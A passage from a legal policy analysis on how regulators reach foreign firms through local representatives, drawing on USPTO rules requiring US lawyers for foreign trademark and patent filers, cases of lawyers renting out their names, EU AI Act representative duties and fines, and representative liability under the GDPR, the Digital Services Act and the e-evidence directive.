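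In June 2026 BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, still gave the bill's referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as its latest action.

An agent for service passes only the first of the four tests. A regulator can send its demand for safety records to a domestic address, but the agent need not have seen those records or answer questions about them. The agent also owes nothing if the company doesn't pay a fine. Any pressure on the provider to change its conduct has to come from other parts of the law, such as the import conditions for cars or the deployer's liability in the AI LEAD Act.

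### Why the trademark office turned to lawyers

The US Patent and Trademark Office registers brand names and logos. An applicant who claims to be using a mark in American commerce must supply a "specimen", such as a photograph of the labelled product. Between fiscal years 2015 and 2017, applications from abroad rose from 70,853 to 115,402 a year, and the share filed without a lawyer rose from 25% to 44%. Many applicants submitted mocked-up or digitally altered specimens, often with help from foreign filing firms that had no right to represent anyone before the office.

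The USPTO's *Requirement of U.S. Licensed Attorney for Foreign Trademark Applicants and Registrants* (2019) explains why the office's existing sanctions had failed. The office could order a filer to explain a suspicious application, but this rarely worked with people overseas who might not read English. Prosecuting a foreigner for false statements was even harder. The office could also write to a foreign government, which did not have to act. When it banned a filing firm, the firm typically carried on, often on a larger scale. The office couldn't be sure of warning the affected applicants, because many of the addresses on file were false or belonged to the banned firm. It estimated that tens of thousands of applications were tainted.

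Privacy and AI regulators have much the same difficulties with foreign companies. The USPTO responded to them by requiring an intermediary it could discipline.

### How the lawyer rule works

Since 3 August 2019, anyone whose permanent home or main place of business is outside the United States has needed a lawyer in good standing with an American state bar to deal with the USPTO over trademarks. The procedure is simple:

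1. The applicant names the lawyer on the form, with contact details and bar information.
2. If the form names no lawyer, the application still receives a filing date, which two treaties require. The office then tells the applicant to appoint one and treats the application as abandoned if they miss the deadline, which was six months when the rule began.
3. By submitting a paper, the lawyer makes nearly the same promise about its facts that Rule 11 requires in court.
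4. The office can reprimand, suspend or exclude a careless lawyer and notify the state bar. It can also end the application.

The USPTO said lawyers had an independent duty to look into whether a specimen was genuine, rejecting the view of a commenter on the draft rule that they could rely on a client's sworn statement. In a later disciplinary case, the *Zhu Final Order*, the office described what it expects as a "bona fide review" of specimens.

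Of those who commented, 74% supported the rule. Some predicted that applicants would invent American addresses or misuse lawyers' details. The office replied that it lacked the resources to investigate every address but would train its examiners to notice suspicious ones. Moran, in *New Trademark Rule Requires Foreign Applicants and Registrants to Use U.S.-Licensed Attorney*, soon warned that lawyers were already being offered money for the use of their bar details, which suggested that the sceptics were right.

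### Lawyers who rented out their names

On 31 July 2019, three days before the rule took effect, a person named Wen, who was connected with a Chinese filing firm, looked for an American lawyer on Fiverr, a freelancing website. The firm would prepare the applications itself but wanted "to use your name as our domestic REP". The lawyer agreed to $30 an application and did not review the applications, according to a disciplinary order quoted by the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner.

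The USPTO based its estimate of the rule's cost on a median charge of $775 for preparing and filing an application. A $30 fee would pay for six minutes of work by a lawyer who bills $300 an hour.

Jie Luo, who ran a one-lawyer firm in New York, was the lawyer of record on about 10,657 applications between April 2020 and July 2023, or roughly a dozen every working day. Most or all came from abroad through filing firms, several of them in Shenzhen. These firms sent him a draft application and a declaration apparently signed by the applicant, and he received about $35 for each application that arrived ready to file. He sent any questions to the filing firm, not the applicant.

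According to the complaint in the USPTO's *In the Matter of Jie Luo*, Luo signed some applicants' names himself. The office's computer records showed that applicants based in China had apparently signed their declarations on the New York computer that filed them. In June 2021 the USPTO published an order accusing Huanyee, one of Luo's partner firms, of forging lawyers' signatures. Luo read it that August but, according to the complaint, took no adequate steps to protect his own credentials. The next month one of his partner firms filed papers in his name. The office emailed him a copy of each, and he didn't review them. In October 2024 he agreed to exclusion from trademark practice without admitting the allegations.

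According to China IP Law Update's *NY Attorney Suspended for Filing Over 18,000 U.S. Trademark Applications* (2022), the USPTO suspended another, busier New York lawyer who had filed some 18,300 applications for Chinese agents, too many to review properly. The USPTO's *Chen Final Order* concerns a lawyer of record on about 7,100 filings, who generally earned $60 to $80 for each application. When Luo left, the office listed 38 earlier orders against trademark practitioners over signatures, supervision or careless checking. It had issued 32 of them since the lawyer rule took effect, though some may not involve foreign clients.

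Some filing firms submitted papers without a lawyer's consent. China IP Law Update reported in 2022 that officials had accused Chinese firms of filing in the name of a dead lawyer. In June 2025 the USPTO sanctioned Stelcore Management Services for entering false signatures of applicants and lawyers.

### Mass terminations, and what they show

The largest case concerns a Shenzhen group known as Seller Growth. USPTO disciplinary papers show that one American lawyer was working with it by October 2019, two months after the rule took effect. In September 2022 the office first ordered the group to explain itself, and it issued further orders in November 2023 and February 2025, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Terminates Over 50,000 Trademark Applications and Registrations*. On 6 August 2025, almost three years after the first order, the USPTO terminated more than 52,000 applications and registrations.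 In the meantime, other businesses had to work around the registrations. A single lawyer was on record for more than 8,000 of the group's filings, according to the law firm Leydig (2025).

Huanyee's case shows that a sanction may matter little to the filing firm itself. The USPTO terminated more than 15,000 of its applications in 2021. Huanyee had advertised a Shenzhen subsidy of up to 3,000 yuan (about $464) for each trademark, many times a lawyer's fee of $35 (Wininger, 2021, *USPTO Sanctions Chinese Trademark Agency by Terminating Over 15,000 U.S. Trademark Applications*). In January 2026 the office accused the firm again, this time over more than 19,000 submissions that used American lawyers' names and credentials (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Patent Office Threatens to Sanction Chinese Trademark Filing Firm*). Some were filed three minutes apart or less (Varona, 2026, *USPTO Seeks 'Serious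 Sanctions' For Chinese Co.'s 19K Apps*).

The USPTO (2026) had shut down 1,013 user accounts by March 2026. According to its *Fighting fraud* (2026), it issued 11 orders against about 10,500 applications and registrations in the six months to May.

These figures cover only what the office caught, so they can't show whether the average foreign application became more honest after 2019. The office also audits registrations to check that owners use their marks. Since fiscal year 2024, 37% of audited registrations have lost some of the goods or services they covered, but the published total doesn't separate American from foreign owners.

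Even so, the rule has had two clear effects. It gave the office people such as Luo, whose licence and livelihood it could threaten and whose records helped to expose the filing firms. It also left many applicants who previously had no lawyer with one in name only. Much of this second effect arose because the office checked credentials too late. A filing firm could type a lawyer's name and bar number into a form, and the office might not discover until years later that the lawyer had never seen it.

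An AI regulator is better placed to check representatives before accepting them, because it will deal with far fewer companies than the 115,402 foreign applications that the USPTO received in one year. It could write to each representative using the contact details in the bar's own register and ask them to describe the work they've agreed to do. It could also ask about the fee, since a representative paid $30 a month probably isn't reading safety reports.

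### The same rule for patents

Despite this record, the USPTO has adopted a similar requirement for patents. It proposed the change in December 2025, received nine relevant comments, most of them supportive, and brought the rule into force on 20 July 2026. Foreign applicants and patent owners now need a registered patent practitioner, and the office won't accept most papers into the file without that practitioner's signature.

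The rule requiring foreign patent applicants to use a patent practitioner will affect few of them. Of 296,579 foreign patent applications in fiscal year 2022, only 1,217 (0.4%) had no practitioner. One objector called the rule discriminatory and feared it would deter foreign inventors. Officials replied that nearly all other countries already have the same requirement.

The USPTO's better argument for the rule is that a practitioner makes it easier to get information. *Required Use by Foreign Applicants and Patent Owners of a Patent Practitioner* (2026) describes how an unrepresented applicant suspected of, for instance, falsely claiming a reduced fee can abandon the application, which in effect ends the office's ability to ask questions, and then file again. A practitioner remains answerable after the application is abandoned and has a professional duty to cooperate with investigations.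 An AI provider could similarly withdraw a chatbot halfway through an inquiry, so a representative's duty to answer should continue after the product is withdrawn.

Serving papers on a representative does not guarantee that the client sees them. In October 2024 the USPTO ended 86 patent applications and sent the orders to the practitioner of record, which legally counted as delivery. According to the USPTO's *Nama Order*, he did not notify the applicants at the time and only took steps to do so in July 2025, when he withdrew. He also knew of no registered practitioner who had worked on the earlier replies in those cases. A rule for AI should require the representative to return an acknowledgement from a named executive at the provider within a few days, so that the regulator knows someone there has read the notice.

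### Would a lawyer suit an AI provider?

The argument for requiring a lawyer is that the state can discipline one through the licence, as it can local counsel, without setting up a new system. The threat of losing their licences did not stop the lawyers who sold the use of their names, perhaps because they thought nobody would check.

The main objection to using lawyers as representatives is that they owe clients a duty of confidentiality, which already limits what judges can learn from local counsel. Most states base their professional rules on the American Bar Association's model, which allows only limited exceptions to that duty. A regulator may want a representative to disclose what a lawyer must keep confidential. The EU AI Act, for example, requires a representative to stop representing a provider that is breaking the Act and to inform the authorities. A lawyer who reported an ordinary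 client this way, with no law requiring it, could face discipline.

Legislators can override lawyers' duty of confidentiality. The model rules allow disclosure when another law requires it or the client gives informed consent, so a statute could impose a clear duty to report and require the provider to accept it in the mandate. Lawyers are likely to resist. In 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that lawyers who couldn't get a company to deal with a serious violation should in some cases withdraw and notify the regulator. The bar objected strongly, and the SEC instead required lawyers to report the problem up to the company's own directors and made telling the regulator optional.

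A more modest duty may be enough for many purposes. Lawyers before the USPTO must already be candid about what they file, and the complaint against Luo accused him of failing to tell the office about applications he knew were improperly signed. An AI representative could likewise have to correct or withdraw any false statement they had submitted, without having to tell the regulator everything else they learned. This would cover a misleading safety report, but not a dangerous fault that the regulator had never asked about.

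The USPTO's conduct rules exempt confidential client information from the duty to cooperate with investigations. A drafter who wants answers about the provider, and not just about the lawyer, has to write that requirement into the law.

Another option is to treat the role as something other than legal work, which would remove most of the conflict. The lawyer would tell the provider in writing that they are not acting as its lawyer and that the usual protections don't apply. But the professional rules on competence and diligence may then no longer cover the work, and those rules are part of the reason for choosing a lawyer. Bars could still punish dishonesty, which the model rules forbid in any capacity, but they might not be able to punish a lack of diligence.

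A lawyer who serves as the representative would also have a conflict of interest under the model rules if they could be fined for the provider's failures. They would have money at stake in how the provider answers the regulator, and might push it to admit or hide a breach to protect themselves. The client's consent does not resolve every such conflict.

The other worry is that a lawyer may not understand the documents. One commenter on the trademark rule wanted lawyers to pass an additional qualification, as patent practitioners do, but the USPTO declined for the time being. Anyone can look at a trademark specimen, such as a photograph of a handbag, and wonder whether someone pasted the label on, but most lawyers would understand little of a table of test results for a general-purpose AI model.

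Lawyers regularly handle material they can't judge alone. In drug litigation, for instance, they hire experts and question the people responsible. A lawyer acting for an AI provider could do the same, and refuse to file a safety document until a named engineer had signed it. This might well catch missing or contradictory evidence, but it would be much less likely to catch a badly designed test.

The patent system may be a better model. Its registered practitioners need not be lawyers. Patent agents, who usually have a scientific or engineering background, pass the patent office's examination and are subject to its conduct rules and sanctions. A regulator could also require AI representatives to pass a technical examination before registering, and it could write their confidentiality rule itself, with an explicit duty to answer its questions. Setting up such a register would take money and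 several years, and a small country might have too few qualified people.

Requiring technical qualifications doesn't stop people from lending their names either. The USPTO's *Li Order* describes a patent practitioner who was one of two on record for thousands of applications between 2014 and 2022. The office later issued show-cause orders in 456 of them. Publishing the number of providers each representative serves would cost little and would help the regulator and the public spot a representative with, for example, 400 clients.

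## What the EU AI Act requires of a provider's representative

The EU AI Act sets none of the entry requirements that the US trademark and patent offices rely on. It defines an authorised representative as any person or company in the Union that has accepted a provider's written mandate, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The representative needs no licence, technical training or minimum capital. A provider could appoint a law firm, a compliance company or its own Irish subsidiary without anyone's approval.

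The EU AI Act requires two kinds of provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the Union (Friedl, 2025). Article 54 covers providers of general-purpose AI models. Article 22 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or an AI safety component in a medical device. According to one of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, there should "under all circumstances" be a person in the Union who can inform the authorities about compliance.

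### Before a general-purpose model goes on the market

A foreign provider must sign a mandate appointing its representative before it first supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. This applies even if the model is free, as long as the company supplies it in the course of business. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that British providers may also need a representative, because Brexit put them outside the EU.

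The provider must give the representative a written mandate and then enable it to do the work. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the mandate must empower the representative to:

- check that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties for the model;
- hold a copy of that documentation, and the provider's contact details, for ten years after the model goes on the market;
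- give the AI Office, when it makes a reasoned request, whatever is needed to demonstrate compliance;
- cooperate with the AI Office and national authorities when they take action over the model, including after another company has built it into a product;
- receive official communications alongside the provider or in its place.

Checking compliance could take very little work or an enormous amount. The representative need only verify the existence of the technical documentation, which covers how the provider trained and tested the model. But it must also verify that the provider has fulfilled its other duties. For the most advanced models, those include assessing and reducing systemic risks, and few people outside the leading developers could judge whether a company has done that well.

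Article 54 doesn't specify how to verify any of this. One representative might accept a signed statement from the provider, while another might read the test reports and question the engineers who wrote them. The second approach seems the better reading of "verify", and it resembles what a careful local counsel does before signing a court filing.

The power to receive communications makes serving papers much easier. The AI Office can send a demand to an address in Dublin or Paris instead of going through a Central Authority in Beijing. The US statute on imported cars goes further and treats a notice delivered to the agent as delivered to the manufacturer. Article 54 has no such provision and relies on the mandate to confer the power. If the mandate omitted that power, the provider would be in breach but could also argue that it never received the notice.

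Article 54 doesn't require the provider to file the representative's name anywhere. The AI Office can ask the representative for a copy of the mandate, but only if it knows who the representative is. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would avoid this problem with a public register of agents. Without a register, the AI Office could ask every provider it knows of to name its representative.

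### The duty to resign and report

A representative must end the mandate if it considers, or has reason to consider, that the provider is breaking the Act. It must then immediately tell the AI Office that it has done so and why. This resembles a rule that the SEC proposed for lawyers in 2002 and dropped after the bar objected.

The words "has reason to consider" cover a representative who ignored the evidence, so one whose files contain a safety evaluation with half the results missing can't easily plead ignorance. Judge Clarke reasoned similarly in Oregon when he held that Murphy's serious concerns about his colleagues should have made him look at their briefs.

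Read literally, the representative's duty to end its mandate applies to any breach, however small, and gives the provider no time to fix the problem first. A provider could lose its representative for publishing its training-data summary a week late. More seriously, the AI Office loses its contact in the Union just as it learns that something is wrong. Article 54 sets no deadline for naming a replacement and doesn't specify who keeps the ten-year file in the meantime.

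American courts handle this better, since local counsel often can't leave a case without a replacement or the judge's permission. An AI rule could likewise require the representative to report the breach immediately but keep receiving notices until a successor accepts the role.

Unless somebody checks whether commercial representatives are looking for breaches, the duty to resign also gives them a reason not to look, because a representative that finds a breach has to give up the client and the fee.

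### The exemption for open-source models

Article 54 exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute it. To qualify, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information about its architecture and use. A licence that forbids commercial use would probably fail because it restricts use.

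The exemption does not cover models that present systemic risks. The Act presumes that a model presents such risks if it exceeds a threshold, which the European Commission can change. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, but the provider initially judges whether it qualifies for the exemption. If a developer in Hangzhou wrongly decides that it is exempt, it will have no representative, and the AI Office will have to raise the matter with it in China.

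Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, exempt providers don't have to produce technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content, and cooperate with the authorities. The AI Office can check online whether the summary exists, but to see a copyright policy it may have to write to a company abroad that has no representative in the Union.

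There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because many open-source developers are small and anyone can download and test their models without asking them. But testing a model reveals much less about its training data, which the remaining duties mostly concern. The exemption also covers companies that only give their models away, and these are the hardest for a regulator to reach.

### What changes for high-risk systems

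The European Commission's *Article 22* follows the same pattern of a written mandate, a ten-year file, answers on request and a duty to resign. The main differences are these:

- Checks: the representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity (a formal statement that the system meets the Act's requirements), and has carried out the right assessment procedure. It has no general duty to verify that the provider has met all its obligations.
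- Files: it also keeps the declaration and any certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products.
- Logs: it must give authorities access to the records that the system generates automatically, if the provider controls them.
- Registration: it enters the system in an EU database where the Act requires this. If the provider does so itself, the representative checks that its own details are correct.
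- Reports: when it resigns, it tells the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale, and any notified body involved.

Article 22 has no exemption for open-source systems. The Act leaves most open-source AI systems alone, but not those that count as high-risk.

For high-risk systems, Article 23 also requires an importer to check that the provider has appointed a representative before the importer puts the system on the EU market. An importer is a person or company in the Union that puts an AI system on the market under a foreign company's name, and the authorities can fine it for neglecting its duties. This works somewhat like the US power to hold cars at the port, and it should work best for physical products such as scanners. A provider that sells online access directly to European customers may have no importer, and the definition of an importer doesn't cover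 general-purpose models.

Article 83 of the AI Act treats a high-risk system's lack of a representative as "formal non-compliance". The market surveillance authority tells the provider to fix this and may set a deadline. If the provider still names nobody, the authority must take proportionate steps to restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous, which makes a missing representative one of the easiest breaches to act on.

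### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them nine days earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 54, for general-purpose models new to the market |
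| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 54, for general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 22, for systems used in listed sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 22, for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

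Article 22 will not apply to many high-risk systems even after these dates. The rules cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt unless the design changes significantly. A foreign provider could therefore keep selling an unchanged system for years without naming a representative. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

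The Commission can also limit Article 22 for AI inside regulated products if the product's own safety law gives equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which duties it will limit. Medical devices are an obvious candidate, since their makers already have to name a representative. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime. Article 22 isn't among the parts of the AI Act that the Omnibus says machinery law must now reflect. Any duty to have a local contact for an AI safety system in an industrial robot will therefore have to come from product law.

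### Asking for information under Article 91

The European Commission's new powers over general-purpose models let it demand information, test models, require changes and impose fines. Its AI Office calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and expects to use the formal powers when discussions are not enough. The office had been talking to developers of the most advanced models for a year before the powers took effect, and most of those developers have signed the EU's code of practice. For companies like these, the representative may matter little, because the AI Office already knows whom to contact.

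According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can formally request the documentation a provider must keep and any additional information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 91 requires the provider "or its representative" to supply the information, but it is unclear whether this means the authorised representative. The passage closely follows the EU's 2003 competition regulation, which has no authorised representatives and uses the word for people who act for a firm's owners. On that reading, Article 91 refers to directors and others with legal authority to speak for the company. This makes little practical difference to whether the authorised representative must answer, since its mandate already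 includes giving the AI Office information on request. It matters more for penalties, because Article 91 is the provision that the fines refer to.

Lawyers may also supply information for their clients, but the clients remain fully responsible if it is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. This is almost the reverse of Rule 11, which makes a lawyer who signs a court filing personally responsible for it. The EU approach places responsibility on the company that has the facts, and the company can't avoid it by blaming its law firm. However, the person sending the answer has less reason to check it.

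That sentence covers only lawyers and their clients. If a compliance company representing a provider incorrectly reports the results of a safety test, the provider might argue that the mistake was its representative's alone, because the Commission can fine a provider for a wrong answer only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission could reply that the provider was negligent to let an ill-informed representative answer. A law that made the provider responsible for answers from any representative would resolve this dispute.

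Article 92, which lets the Commission test a model, uses similar wording. The text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya allows the Commission to ask for access through an API (an interface that lets software use the model) or for source code. A representative who holds only documents can't provide either, so the request will go to the provider's engineers abroad.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their provider's own general-purpose model. The Office can enter an operator's business premises in the Union, copy records and question staff. It can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that doesn't answer a binding request. The provisions on fines for general-purpose models themselves don't clearly allow daily penalties. The Act counts authorised representatives as "operators" but describes the AI Office's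 new authority as covering providers and some deployers, so it is unclear whether inspectors could enter a representative's office.

### Who can be fined

The Act treats the two kinds of representative differently. Article 99 sets fines for representatives who breach their duties under Article 22, up to €15 million or 3% of the offender's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XII*). Giving national authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

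The maximum fines are much lower for a small firm, because the lower of the two limits applies to small and medium-sized businesses. A representative with a turnover of €1 million could face at most €30,000 for neglecting its duties and €10,000 for a misleading answer. A large provider's own subsidiary would not normally qualify for the lower limit, since the EU's definition of a small business takes linked companies into account.

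Article 99 doesn't mention representatives under Article 54. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine only the providers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It therefore cannot use Article 101 to fine a representative that never opened its client's documentation, or one that noticed a breach and kept quiet.

A member state might try to get round this by penalising an Article 54 representative under Article 99, which also tells member states to set penalties for "any infringement" by operators, including authorised representatives. But the Commission alone enforces the chapter on general-purpose models, so a national fine would be open to challenge. A representative that misled a national authority would be at greater risk of a fine, because the fine for misleading answers isn't limited to high-risk systems.

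So the representative with the broader duty to verify compliance faces no clear fine. Lawmakers may have intended this so that the Commission could concentrate on a few large developers. Even so, little except the risk to its reputation deters that representative from being careless.

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for failing to name a representative, because Article 101 covers breaches of the Act's relevant provisions generally. It can also use Article 93 to request that the provider comply with Article 54, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For a high-risk system, Article 99 sets fines for breaches of the provider duties listed in Article 16, and appointing a representative isn't on that list. National authorities would have to rely on their own country's penalties or on the power to restrict the system. The AI Office can also fine providers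 for breaches that Article 99 doesn't list, but only for the systems it supervises.

Articles 22 and 54 do not make the representative pay the provider's fine, and neither does Article 27 of the GDPR. However, EU product liability law can make a representative compensate people injured by a defective product.

### The representative and local counsel compared

| | US local counsel | AI Act representative |
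|---|---|---|
| Who may serve | A locally licensed lawyer | Anyone in the EU with a written mandate |
| Check at the start | The judge decides whether to admit the outside lawyer | None |
| Responsibility for filings | Personal, for each paper signed | No signature needed on each answer |
| Leaving | Often needs the judge's permission or a replacement | Compulsory if the provider breaks the Act |
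| Telling the authority | Limited by the duty of confidentiality | Must report the resignation and the reasons |
| Personal penalty | Fines, costs, disqualification, referral to the bar | Fines for high-risk systems; no clear fine for general-purpose models |

The AI Act requires more disclosure than American practice does. An authorised representative must report its reasons for resigning even if the provider objects, while confidentiality often prevents local counsel from disclosing theirs. The representative's role also lasts longer, since it begins before any dispute and the documents must stay available for ten years.

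The Act lacks two things that made American judges' sanctions effective. It doesn't require the representative to sign each answer, so it is harder to show who checked what, and it doesn't create a licence that a careless representative could lose.

### Complying on paper

Suppose a foreign developer pays a small firm in Tallinn €2,000 a year to represent it. The firm signs a mandate that copies the wording of Article 54. The developer sends a PDF of its technical documentation and a letter stating that it has met all its obligations. After checking that the PDF opens, the firm files both documents. It has never spoken to an engineer, and it does the same for 300 other clients.

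Much of this arrangement looks compliant. The provider has a representative in the Union with a written mandate, the documentation exists, and the AI Office can have a copy within the hour. The weak point is the duty to verify that the provider has fulfilled its obligations, since a letter from the provider doesn't independently confirm that. But the Act doesn't require the firm to record how it verified anything, and the AI Office may not learn that the firm exists until the Office asks.

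Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to enable its representative to do its tasks. If the representative can't answer basic questions because the provider never told it anything, the provider has broken Article 54 and the Commission can fine it. This is probably the Act's most useful protection against appointments in name only, because it penalises the company that saved money by keeping its representative uninformed. However, the fine may be hard to collect if the provider has no assets in the Union.

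The representative can't safely ignore what is in its files. If they contain no evaluation results, it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, so it must resign and report this. If the system is high-risk, an authority could also fine the representative for neglecting its tasks.

These protections only work if somebody tests them, and the AI Office doesn't need to wait for an incident. Soon after a model launches, it could ask the representative for the mandate, the date on which it verified each of the provider's duties, and the name of the person at the provider who answered its questions. It could also ask how many other providers the firm represents. A firm that had done the work could reply in a day or two. The firm in Tallinn would have to forward the questions to its client, and the delay would be a strong sign that it hadn't done the work.

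## Deciding whether the representative pays for the provider's breach

Suppose the AI Office fines the developer that hired the firm in Tallinn. The firm owes none of that fine under the AI Act. If the developer ignores the demand and has no assets in the Union to seize, lawmakers may want to make the firm pay instead. Some existing European laws make a representative pay only for its own mistakes, while others let an injured person claim from it everything the manufacturer owes them.

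| Law | What the representative may have to pay for | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 27 | Its own failure to keep records or give information | The state |
| Digital Services Act, Article 13 | The platform's breaches, on terms the Act leaves open | The state |
| E-evidence directive, Article 3 | Its own or the provider's failure to obey an order for evidence | The state |
| Spain's Organic Law 3/2018, Article 30 | The foreign company's breaches of the GDPR | The state and the people harmed |
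| Medical Device Regulation, Article 11 | Defective devices whose manufacturer neglected its duties | The people harmed |
| Product Liability Directive, Article 8 | Defective products, including software, whoever was at fault | The people harmed |

The order is approximate because fines and compensation are separate debts. The Product Liability Directive exposes representatives to the largest claims from the public, but it does not make them pay a regulator's fine.

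### The GDPR's unclear wording

Under Article 27(4) of the GDPR, a foreign company must authorise its representative to deal with regulators and the public "in addition to or instead of" the company. Article 27(5) preserves legal action against the company itself. Neither paragraph mentions action against the representative, but under the last sentence of Recital 80, as quoted by the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers, the representative "should be subject to enforcement proceedings" if the company does not comply.

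Europe's privacy regulators changed their minds about whether representatives are directly liable under the GDPR. Their draft guidance of November 2018 would have let them fine a representative in the same way as the company, according to Mishcon de Reya's *No direct liability for EU representatives under GDPR, says EDPB* (2019). The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. CEDPO (2019), a confederation of data protection officers' associations, responded to the draft that any rules on enforcement against representatives were "neither explicit nor clear". It doubted that regulators could fine a representative even for withholding information.

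In its final guidelines of November 2019, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) dropped the idea that a representative could be liable in the company's place, concluding that the GDPR creates no such "substitutive liability". Regulators may send the representative a fine imposed on the company, but they can hold the representative itself liable only for two duties of its own: keeping a record of how the company uses personal data and giving the regulator information on request. A French regulator could therefore send a foreign company's €10 million fine to the consultancy in Paris that represents it, but could not collect the money from the consultancy.

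### *Rondón v LexisNexis*

The High Court in London reached a similar conclusion in May 2021, in a dispute described in Bindmans' *Challenging due diligence databases and GDPR* (2021). World Compliance, an American company, owns a database that helps businesses comply with laws against money laundering and terrorist financing. Baldo Sansó Rondón, a businessman living in Italy, objected to his profile in it and sued the company's representative, LexisNexis Risk Solutions UK. He asked the court to order the representative to erase his data, notify everyone who had seen the profile, and pay him compensation.

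LexisNexis argued that a representative is only someone to contact. According to Lewis Silkin's *Standing in the shoes of controllers* (2021), it compared itself to a legal adviser, who cannot be sued in place of a client. Rondón replied that the GDPR defines a representative as someone who represents the company in its legal obligations, and that its purpose is to ensure compliance. He argued that the representative was the foreign company's local embodiment and shared its liability.

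Mrs Justice Collins Rice struck out the claim. She rejected the idea that a representative is a mere postbox, because it must be available to the public, keep records and cooperate with regulators. But she found several objections to making it answer for everything the company does:

- Liability on that scale would be a far more ambitious policy than the GDPR's articles express. Lawmakers who wanted it would have written it into an article, and in a passage quoted by Bird & Bird the judge declined to let one sentence of a recital bring it in by an "interpretative sidewind".
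- Foreign companies would have to bring all their liability onshore before they could lawfully handle Europeans' data, and the text does not ask for that.
- Courts can order a company to correct or erase data. As Pinsent Masons reports, the judge thought that a representative standing in the company's shoes would need the power to do this itself or to make the company do it. She could not see that the GDPR gave it either power.

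The point about control is a good answer to Rondón's request for erasure but a weaker one to his request for compensation, since a representative can pay damages without controlling the data. The judgment on compensation depends mostly on the wording of the legislation, so a legislature that wants the representative to pay can say so in an article.

Bindmans notes that people in Rondón's position must now ask the court for permission to serve the company abroad. Collins Rice gave permission to appeal, but the parties settled before the hearing due in January 2022, according to Global Data Review's *LexisNexis Article 27 liability case settles*. Her ruling is persuasive but not binding in EU courts, which could still give Recital 80 more weight.

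### Spain's different answer

Spain had already chosen the opposite rule under the same regulation. Article 30 of its Organic Law 3/2018 (BOE, 2018) applies when a foreign company uses the data of people in Spain. The Spanish regulator may then impose the GDPR's measures on the representative jointly and severally with the company. Both are also jointly liable for damages. A representative that pays can try to recover the money from whoever is responsible.

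Nobody seems to have tested this rule. EDPO's *GDPR and UK GDPR Representative Liability*, a comparison by a firm that sells representative services, warns clients about Spain without citing a case, and the Spanish regulator's decisions appear to include none. A representative fined under the rule would probably argue that Spain cannot add a liability that, in the EDPB's view, the GDPR does not create. Spain could reply that the GDPR lets member states give their regulators more powers.

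The Spanish rule depends on where the affected people are, so as worded, a company with Spanish users cannot escape it by hiring a representative in Dublin. Collecting a Spanish fine from a Dublin firm might still be difficult. An AI law that depended on the representative's address would be easier to enforce, but within a federation or a union of states it would push providers to appoint representatives in the most lenient member.

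### Platforms and orders for evidence

The Digital Services Act provides for the representative's liability in an article, where Collins Rice thought lawmakers would put it if they intended it. Article 13(3) makes it possible to hold a platform's legal representative liable for breaches of the Act, without affecting the platform's own liability. The Act does not settle how much the representative can owe, whether the authority must pursue the platform first, or whether a representative that did its job properly has a defence. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 13(2), which requires the platform to give its representative the powers and resources to cooperate with authorities and comply with their decisions.

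The e-evidence directive is narrower and more precise. It supports a system in which a prosecutor or court in one EU country can order a service provider in another to hand over data, such as emails, for a criminal case. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) requires a provider from outside the Union to appoint a legal representative for these orders. Its main provisions on liability fit together closely:

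1. The provider must give the representative the powers and resources it needs to comply.
2. The member state where the representative is based must verify that it has received them.
3. If an order goes unanswered, the authorities can penalise the provider, the representative or both, whichever of them caused the failure.
4. Neither can plead that their internal procedures were inadequate, and the representative cannot excuse itself by claiming that it had no power to deliver the data.

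The joint liability does not cover conduct that is a crime in the country imposing the penalty. Companies can agree between themselves who ultimately pays. Ignoring an order can lead to a fine of up to 2% of the provider's worldwide turnover, according to Prighter's *EU e-Evidence*, but member states cannot ban the service as a penalty.

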